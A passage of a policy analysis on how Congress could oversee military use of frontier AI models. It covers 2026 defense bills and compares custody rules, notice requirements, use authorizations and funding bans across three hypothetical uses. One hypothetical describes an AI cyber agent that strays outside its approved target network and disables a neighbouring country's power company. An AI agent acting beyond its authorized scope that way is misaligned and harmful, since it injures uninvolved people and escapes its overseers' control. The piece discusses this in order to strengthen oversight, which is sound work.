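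A single command would also have a strong interest in fielding autonomous weapons quickly, because its budget and reputation would depend on them. That is a reason to keep responsibility for testing them outside the command.

### The defense spending bill

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a committee draft dated November 15. A ban on spending for a particular use of AI would normally appear among the bill's general provisions and last one fiscal year.

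The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. Its headline priorities include additional money for munitions, drones and counter-drone technology, air and missile defense, and shipbuilding. They do not include limits on how the military uses AI, though such limits could appear elsewhere in the bill.

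Any condition would also take effect only if the bill became law. The committee noted that fiscal 2025 was the first full year the military spent under stopgap funding. Stopgap bills mostly continue the previous year's funding on the same terms, so Congress would have to write a new limit on AI into the stopgap bill.

### The position in December

Government funding was due to run out on December 11. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune started moving a shell bill that could carry stopgap funding, the defense act and other year-end legislation. He said the defense act had "come together" in a way that could pass if it were attached to another bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the talks also covered a Democratic proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran. Senate Republicans were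 warming to the proposal, but it was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would agree.

By December 7 the Senate was close to releasing text, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026), which quoted Politico. House Republican leaders preferred to pass a stopgap first and perhaps take up the defense act in a separate package the following week. The House's December 8 stopgap draft would fund the government until March 19, 2027, and its table of contents lists no defense policy division. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed the House bill and its supporting documents but no compromise bill.

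The argument over Iran could hurt the AI provisions. Democrats can hold out for only a limited number of demands, and a ban on funding a current war matters more than a rule on targeting records. AI limits that the administration can easily accept, such as the nuclear ban, should have the best chance in such a trade.

If no defense act passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, S. 4784 and H.R. 8800 both expire and the committees must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers and could write stricter AI provisions, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Congress has long finished the act every year, so passage by January 3 is much more likely than not.

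### A law that Congress can rewrite every year

Even if the AI sections pass, Congress can change them in the next defense act. A permanent provision lasts until another law removes it, but the yearly act gives opponents a regular chance to add a repeal or a broader waiver to a bill of several thousand pages. Members who object must then vote against the whole bill, including pay for the troops, to stop the change. Congress loosened its limits on low-yield warheads this way in 2003 and 2018.

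S. 4784 shows how often Congress changes reporting laws. Section 1071 deals with notice of sensitive military operations, section 1607 would modify the quarterly reports on cyber operations, and section 1073 would repeal some existing reporting requirements. Some changes strengthen a law, as when Congress added the 48-hour deadline for notice of raids. Rules on AI will need similar amendments because the systems they describe will change within months.

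One-year provisions are easier to end because opponents can leave them out of the next act. The anti-satellite test ban survived because its supporters won the argument every year. A rule on targeting records would have fewer defenders, and members of Congress would have little public evidence of whether it was working unless the department published information about the incidents it recorded.

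## Four designs applied to three military uses of a frontier model

Congress wrote its custody rules, notice requirements, use authorizations and funding bans with bombs, covert operations and wars in mind, and a frontier model differs from all of these. The three hypothetical uses below show how each design would apply to a model.

- A target list: during a 38-day air campaign, a model reads intelligence reports and proposes 1,000 targets a day. Officers approve or reject each one, and aircraft strike those they approve.
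- A cyber agent: an AI agent has orders to break into a foreign air defense network and shut it down. It finds a link to a maintenance contractor, follows it, and ends up disabling computers at a power company in a neighboring country.
- A data search: a military intelligence office buys phone location and web browsing records on 50 million US residents. A model searches them for people who behave like known spies and returns 2,000 names.

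The table shows who would learn of each use first under each design, when, and what that person or body could do.

| | Target list | Cyber agent | Data search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody rule | The official holding the model, before it joins the targeting system; could refuse | The official holding the model, before launch; could cut the agent off | The office holding the records, before each search; could keep them back |
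| Notice requirement | Committees, before first use and then weekly; could summon the commander or withhold money | Committees, within days of approval and again if the agent strays; could question staff | Committees, before the first search; could press for deletion |
| Use authorization | Congress, before the war; could refuse or set conditions | The president, before launch; could refuse to sign | Congress or a court, before the search; could refuse |
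| Funding ban | Appropriators, in the yearly budget; could hold back the software's money | Insiders, if anyone; could report a breach | Auditors, when the office pays a data broker; could report illegal spending |

### What is public about AI in targeting

Most of the public evidence concerns Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts drone video, satellite images, radar and written reports on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps the Pentagon has shown in public demonstrations. Image-recognition models put a box around a possible target. An officer selects it, and the software compares nearby aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one of these options, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

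Adding language models lets users question all this material in plain English, find patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from image recognition.

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer swore in a court filing that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work in the Iran war. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says the filing covered strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or 500 a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reported a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's total was above 1,000, so the hypothetical campaign keeps up roughly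 that pace throughout.

These figures are counts of strikes. They don't show how many targets the software proposed, how many the officers rejected or how long anyone looked at each one. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

### A thousand targets a day

If an officer spends 20 seconds on each target, approving 1,000 targets takes about 5.6 hours, which one person could do in a shift. At five minutes each, it takes about 83 hours, which would require eleven officers each working an eight-hour shift.

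The military has been cutting the number of people who do this work. CSIS quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Twenty people working eight-hour shifts would have less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets a day, even if they did nothing else. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

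**Notice.** Existing law gives the department 48 hours to report a raid to kill or capture a particular person. If Congress extended that rule to every strike, the committees would receive 1,000 notices a day and 38,000 over the campaign. The military could hit about 2,000 targets before the first notice was due. The duty to notify therefore has to apply to the system or the category of use.

One notice before the campaign could name the model, the officials who approve its proposals and the tests the department has run. Weekly figures could then show how many targets the model proposed, what share the officers rejected and how long they typically spent on each. If the first week's figures showed that officers rejected four of every 1,000 targets and typically spent 12 seconds on each, the committees could summon the commander or ask for the logs while a month of the campaign remained.

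**Use authorization.** A 60-day limit like the one in the War Powers Resolution would have no effect, because the campaign ends 22 days before the limit. A ten-day limit would force a vote in the middle of the fighting, when few members would want to take a tool away from troops. Congress would have to approve the system before its first use, which in practice means in peacetime. It could then study test results, but it would be approving the system for a conflict it could not yet picture.

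**Custody.** Suppose the chief digital and AI officer held the model and could connect it to a targeting system only on the secretary's written order. The officer would learn of the plan before anyone in Congress and could insist on finishing the tests first. After the model was connected, the officer would see no more of the targets than the committees did, unless the officer's staff also kept the logs.

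**Funding ban.** A ban on buying the model would come too late, because the department already has access to it and another 1,000 proposals cost very little. Congress has more leverage over Maven itself. In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered it to become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. For fiscal 2027 the department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, according to CSIS. Congress could withhold part of that money until the weekly totals arrived. Cutting all of the money would also take away the map that shows officers where civilians and friendly forces are.

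### The agent that left its network

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a notice rule for this kind of case. A government that authorizes an offensive cyber system able to act without human approval would have 72 hours to inform a legislative committee with access to secrets, describing the intended targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could also question the technical staff who reviewed the system, in closed session. The paper argues that officials can easily write a misleading summary but would struggle to keep a false story consistent through rounds of questions. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this.

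They contrast the 48-hour rule for raids with the quarterly briefings on military cyber operations, and would close the gap by requiring a report on each deployment. The gap is narrower than they suggest, because two laws they leave out already set 48-hour deadlines for sensitive cyber operations and for the use of cyber weapons. Their proposal would still add to those laws by counting the deadline from authorization and requiring the government to describe the side effects it expects.

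The committees would learn that the hypothetical agent's target was one air defense network. They would learn nothing about the power company, because nobody foresaw that the agent would go there. A second duty, to report any action outside the approved network within 48 hours, would cover this if the operators noticed it. Members could then press the president to warn the neighboring country, but they could not call the agent back. Russia's NotPetya attack in 2017 spread far beyond Ukraine and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries.

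A frontier model needs a lot of specialized computing power, so the agent would probably run on American servers and send commands abroad. Whoever controls those servers could stop the agent in seconds, although any program it had already planted would keep running. If the agent carried a smaller model, that model's weights would be on a foreign company's computers, where the company's engineers or another government could copy them. A custody rule could forbid moving weights onto networks the United States does not control, and give someone outside the operation the power to shut the agent down.

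Congress could hardly debate a single cyberattack in public, so a named official would have to issue a use authorization. Deeks, a law professor who has worked at the National Security Council, proposed in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) that the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk tool. It would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and state the president's conclusion that the use is necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The president would notify certain committees soon afterwards and keep them informed of significant failures.

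Her test covers tools that pose a significant risk to life, or a foreseeable risk of serious damage to foreign relations if they became known. The cyber agent clearly meets it, and the target list probably does too. The data search might not, unless it led directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, which her list also covers. She would also accept a version in which Cabinet officials sign instead of the president. One signature would cover a tool rather than each operation, which limits paperwork but means the president might never hear of this particular target.

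A funding ban would be weakest against the agent. Congress could forbid spending on software that spreads without an operator's command, but such software costs little and the military develops it in secret. Congress would depend on the department's lawyers and on insiders willing to report a breach, as it did with low-yield warhead research in the 1990s.

### The search of purchased records

A funding ban is easier to enforce against the data search because the search begins with a purchase, and an auditor can find the contract and the payment to the broker. If Congress barred the department from buying bulk records on US residents without a court order, a contracting officer would probably stop the search before it began. The office could get around the ban by using records it already had or got free from another agency. To prevent that, the ban would have to cover searches as well as purchases,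 but a search of those records would involve no contract or payment for an auditor to find.

Notice of the search could help even if it came late. A strike is over in minutes, but investigators might take months to follow up 2,000 names, so a committee could still press the office to delete them. The office might describe the search as counterintelligence and inform only the intelligence committees, or as protection of military bases and inform only the defense committees, so a notice law should require it to send the same document to both.

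The use authorizations proposed in O'Keefe (2026), *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suit this search well. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as domestic intelligence gathering, criminal investigations and military deployments at home, and prohibit AI in them by default. To lift the prohibition for one system, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its authorized users, its test results and the changes officials could make later. Congress would then have to pass an ordinary law approving that system alone. Congress would approve testing, development and narrow AI systems in advance.

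O'Keefe argues that the soldiers and civil servants whom AI would replace can refuse an unlawful order, and fear of prosecution gives them a reason to. An AI system may simply obey, and one system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. He thinks Congress should examine such systems as closely as the Senate examines the department heads it confirms. His main example is a system that combines purchased data with camera footage and mortgage applications, finds possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to investigate its opponents and ignore its friends.

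All the uses he suggests protecting are domestic, so applying his design to foreign targeting extends it beyond his proposal. For the data search, Congress would see the proposal before the model searched any records. Congress could require a written reason for each name the model returned. It could also have a court decide on individual searches, as it does for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

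Custody of the records would limit this use more than custody of the weights, which would do little because almost any recent model could run the search. If a separate office kept the records and released a person's file only on a written request, that office would see each query before anyone got an answer.

### Custody when the weapon is a file

The 1946 rule on atomic bombs depended on facts that don't apply to models. The Atomic Energy Commission no longer had a bomb after handing it over, but a company that gives the Pentagon a model's weights keeps a copy, and both can make more. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes this point in rejecting an analogy between weights and scarce materials. An inspector could count the bombs in a vault, but counting copies of weights depends on accurate records of who copied them.

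The government also owned the bombs and all the material that went into them, whereas private companies train frontier models and sell access to similar ones to the public. According to the same paper, no federal agency currently has the power to restrict the release of such models, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Even then, the Pentagon would not be the only one to have them.

The third difference is that a frontier model, unlike an atomic bomb, is also useful for office work. The same model can help plan operations and tidy up a supply report. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes AI spreading through both office software and the systems that run operations. CSIS estimated from Palantir's growth claims that Maven alone had about 80,000 users. Locking up the weights would cut off clerks as well as the targeting cell.

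Custody can still protect weights against theft. War on the Rocks (2025) argues that the most advanced AI labs resemble private nuclear facilities and that the government should stop spies from getting in instead of relying on disclosure afterwards. Such custody keeps foreign governments out, while the 1946 rule also restrained the American military. To do the same for AI, a law would have to settle three practical matters.

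Who holds the weights on classified networks currently depends on each company's contract. A statute could name one Pentagon office as the holder, require it to record every copy, and require a signed order for a stated purpose before a command connects a model to weapons or targeting software. Approval would then apply to the connection, so the clerks could keep their access. The office could also delete a model when its approval ran out, which the commission could not do with a bomb it had handed over.

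**Who may change the safety settings.** Google's and OpenAI's contracts reportedly take opposite approaches to who may change a model's safety settings, and neither gives a say to anyone outside the contract. Congress could require two approvals for any change that lets a model do something it previously refused, one from the command and one from an official outside it, much like the two launch keys for some NATO missiles. Under this rule, a company could not block a lawful use on its own.

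**Who keeps the logs.** A useful log would show what the model proposed, what the officer decided and how many seconds passed in between. If the targeting cell kept the log, investigators would have to ask the people under investigation for it. The Pentagon's testing director or its inspector general could keep it and let congressional committee staff with security clearances read it. Several of this year's Senate bills require records of this kind, but none gives them to an independent office.

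*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) presents a design meant to keep models replaceable and authority with people and the state. Replaceable models would reduce a company's power over the department but make it harder to enforce any rule that names a particular model.

Custody could weaken here as it did with the bomb. By 1950 soldiers were doing most of the Atomic Energy Commission's guard work. A Pentagon office with a small staff would depend on Palantir or a cloud company to run the computers, and could end up with formal custody of a model that other people controlled.

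### A notice law and its loophole

A notice law could begin like this:

> The Secretary of Defense shall notify the defense and intelligence committees in writing before any part of the department first uses a general-purpose AI model to recommend targets, to act on computer networks outside the department's control, or to search records about people in the United States. The duty begins when an official authorizes the use or when the use starts, whichever comes first. The Secretary shall send a further notice within 48 hours of a new model, a new purpose or any action outside the approved limits.

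The second sentence addresses what Malik and colleagues call "withheld establishment". If the duty depends on an official finding that a system is autonomous or high-risk, the executive can avoid the duty by never making the finding. Malik and colleagues would instead attach the duty to the authorization itself. People also start using models without authorization, for instance when an analyst asks a chatbot to rank buildings, so under the draft the first use triggers the duty as well.

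The word "recommend" is the weak point. The department could answer that the model only summarizes reports, while an officer or Maven's own software recommends the targets. This would often be partly true, since several programs and people contribute to each strike. The House defense bill has broader wording. According to Just Security, its section on updating Pentagon policy covers AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. That would include the summaries, but also some harmless uses, such as sorting satellite images for an analyst who then checks the results.

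Congress can err toward a broad reporting duty because the notices would be few. If four companies each supplied a new model every month for all three uses, the committees would receive 144 notices a year. To help enforce the duty, Congress could bar spending on any use that the secretary had not reported.

### A use authorization and its loophole

A use authorization is harder to draft because it must leave room for emergencies:

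> The department may not use a general-purpose AI model to propose targets for lethal force, or to search records about people in the United States, unless a later law names the system, its purpose and its limits. Each approval lasts two years. If an enemy attacks the United States or its forces, the President may approve a system for 30 days by a signed determination, which he must send to Congress within 48 hours.

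The emergency clause is the obvious way around the restriction. Almost any war brings an attack on American forces, so the president could sign an approval on the first day. That approval would last 30 days, eight fewer than the 38-day campaign, but on day 31 he could approve a second "system" containing a different company's model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, although retraining the staff takes much longer.

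Congress could close this gap by applying a single 30-day limit to the use for the whole conflict, whichever model the military runs. The limit would still have the same weakness as the War Powers Resolution. A president who continued the use past day 30 would cite his power as commander in chief, and it is unclear whether anyone could get a court to rule on that claim.

An approval that named only "Maven" would have the opposite problem, because Palantir keeps adding functions to Maven and connecting outside software to it. In two years, the name could cover far more than it did when Congress voted. The 2001 authorization for war against al-Qaeda expanded in much the same way. O'Keefe would have Congress list permitted changes, such as security fixes, and prohibit adapting a system to riskier uses. In the riskiest cases, breaking any condition would cancel the approval.

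He would also punish officials who willfully break the rule and vendors who willfully help them. Vendor liability would give companies a legal reason to ask what the department is doing with their models. It would work best where companies can see some of that use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes keeping the company's security-cleared staff "in the loop". By contrast, Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it could hardly have knowingly helped officials break the rule.

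### The case for waiting, and the replies

The technology has changed faster than Congress usually legislates. Project Maven began in 2017 with image recognition, and Palantir announced in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks. A law written in 2023 around image recognition would have missed language models. Evidence also goes out of date, and Congress could easily have written Maven's early test results into law. Just Security reports that in those tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. CSIS says Maven's performance has since improved dramatically.

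This is a good argument against naming a technology or an error rate in a statute, but a much weaker one against a rule about a use. "Recommending a target" and "searching records about people in the United States" meant the same things in 2017 as they do now. A two-year expiry would make Congress revisit whatever it got wrong.

Secrecy is a more serious objection to a public vote than to a private notice. An enemy who knew which model proposed targets could study its weaknesses and feed it false signals. A classified annex can hold the model's name and test results, but members would then be voting on something they could not explain to voters. Malik and colleagues found that, of six democracies, only the United States might have committees that could lawfully receive a report on a particular operation under way. Australian law rules out reviews of particular operations entirely. In Canada,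 a minister can block a review while an operation continues, but must give reasons and lift the block when it ends. A similar rule in the United States would postpone the hearing, but the notice would still arrive on time.

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and knows too little about AI. He proposes a new congressional office whose technical experts, divided into majority and minority staff, could examine secret systems and the tests behind them. He notes that early Congresses decided matters as small as soldiers' daily rations. Even so, the objection is strong against use authorizations, because one stalled bill could keep a valuable system out of service for years. It is much weaker against notice requirements, which need no further vote once enacted. Deeks similarly said in a lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University that it is generally easier to agree on procedure than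 on substance.

Defense Secretary Hegseth objects to the limits themselves. He said in January that the department would choose accurate models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The strongest argument for his position is that a better model helps troops win sooner and may spare civilians whom a tired analyst would overlook, so delay leads to more deaths. That is a reason to approve models quickly and let the military test them freely, but not to keep the committees from knowing which systems are in use. Some of the administration's own language also supports limits. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers.

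The argument for acting now is that limits get harder to impose with time. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that weapons programs gather supporters and forces come to depend on their systems, so Congress can set conditions more easily before a system is fielded than after. Maven, with tens of thousands of users and a new place in the budget, is already close to the point where limits are hard to impose. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, adds that a law, unlike a company's own limits, outlasts a change of supplier or president. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, called on December 2 for decisive action by Congress, not just the states, on a technology central to national security.

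The Pentagon has partly accepted the principle. Lawfare reported that during the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael said no company could impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He was arguing against the company's limits, but by the same reasoning the department would have to follow limits that Congress passed.

Under "any lawful use" contracts, a hasty, loosely written law could also do more harm than none, because the department could treat every use the law regulated but did not forbid as approved by Congress. Under the *Youngstown* test, that would strengthen the president's position in court. Congress could add a sentence saying that the law does not authorize any use of AI. But the War Powers Resolution has a similar sentence about funding, and the Justice Department argued its way around it after the Kosovo war. Drafters would be wise to list the forbidden uses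 as well.
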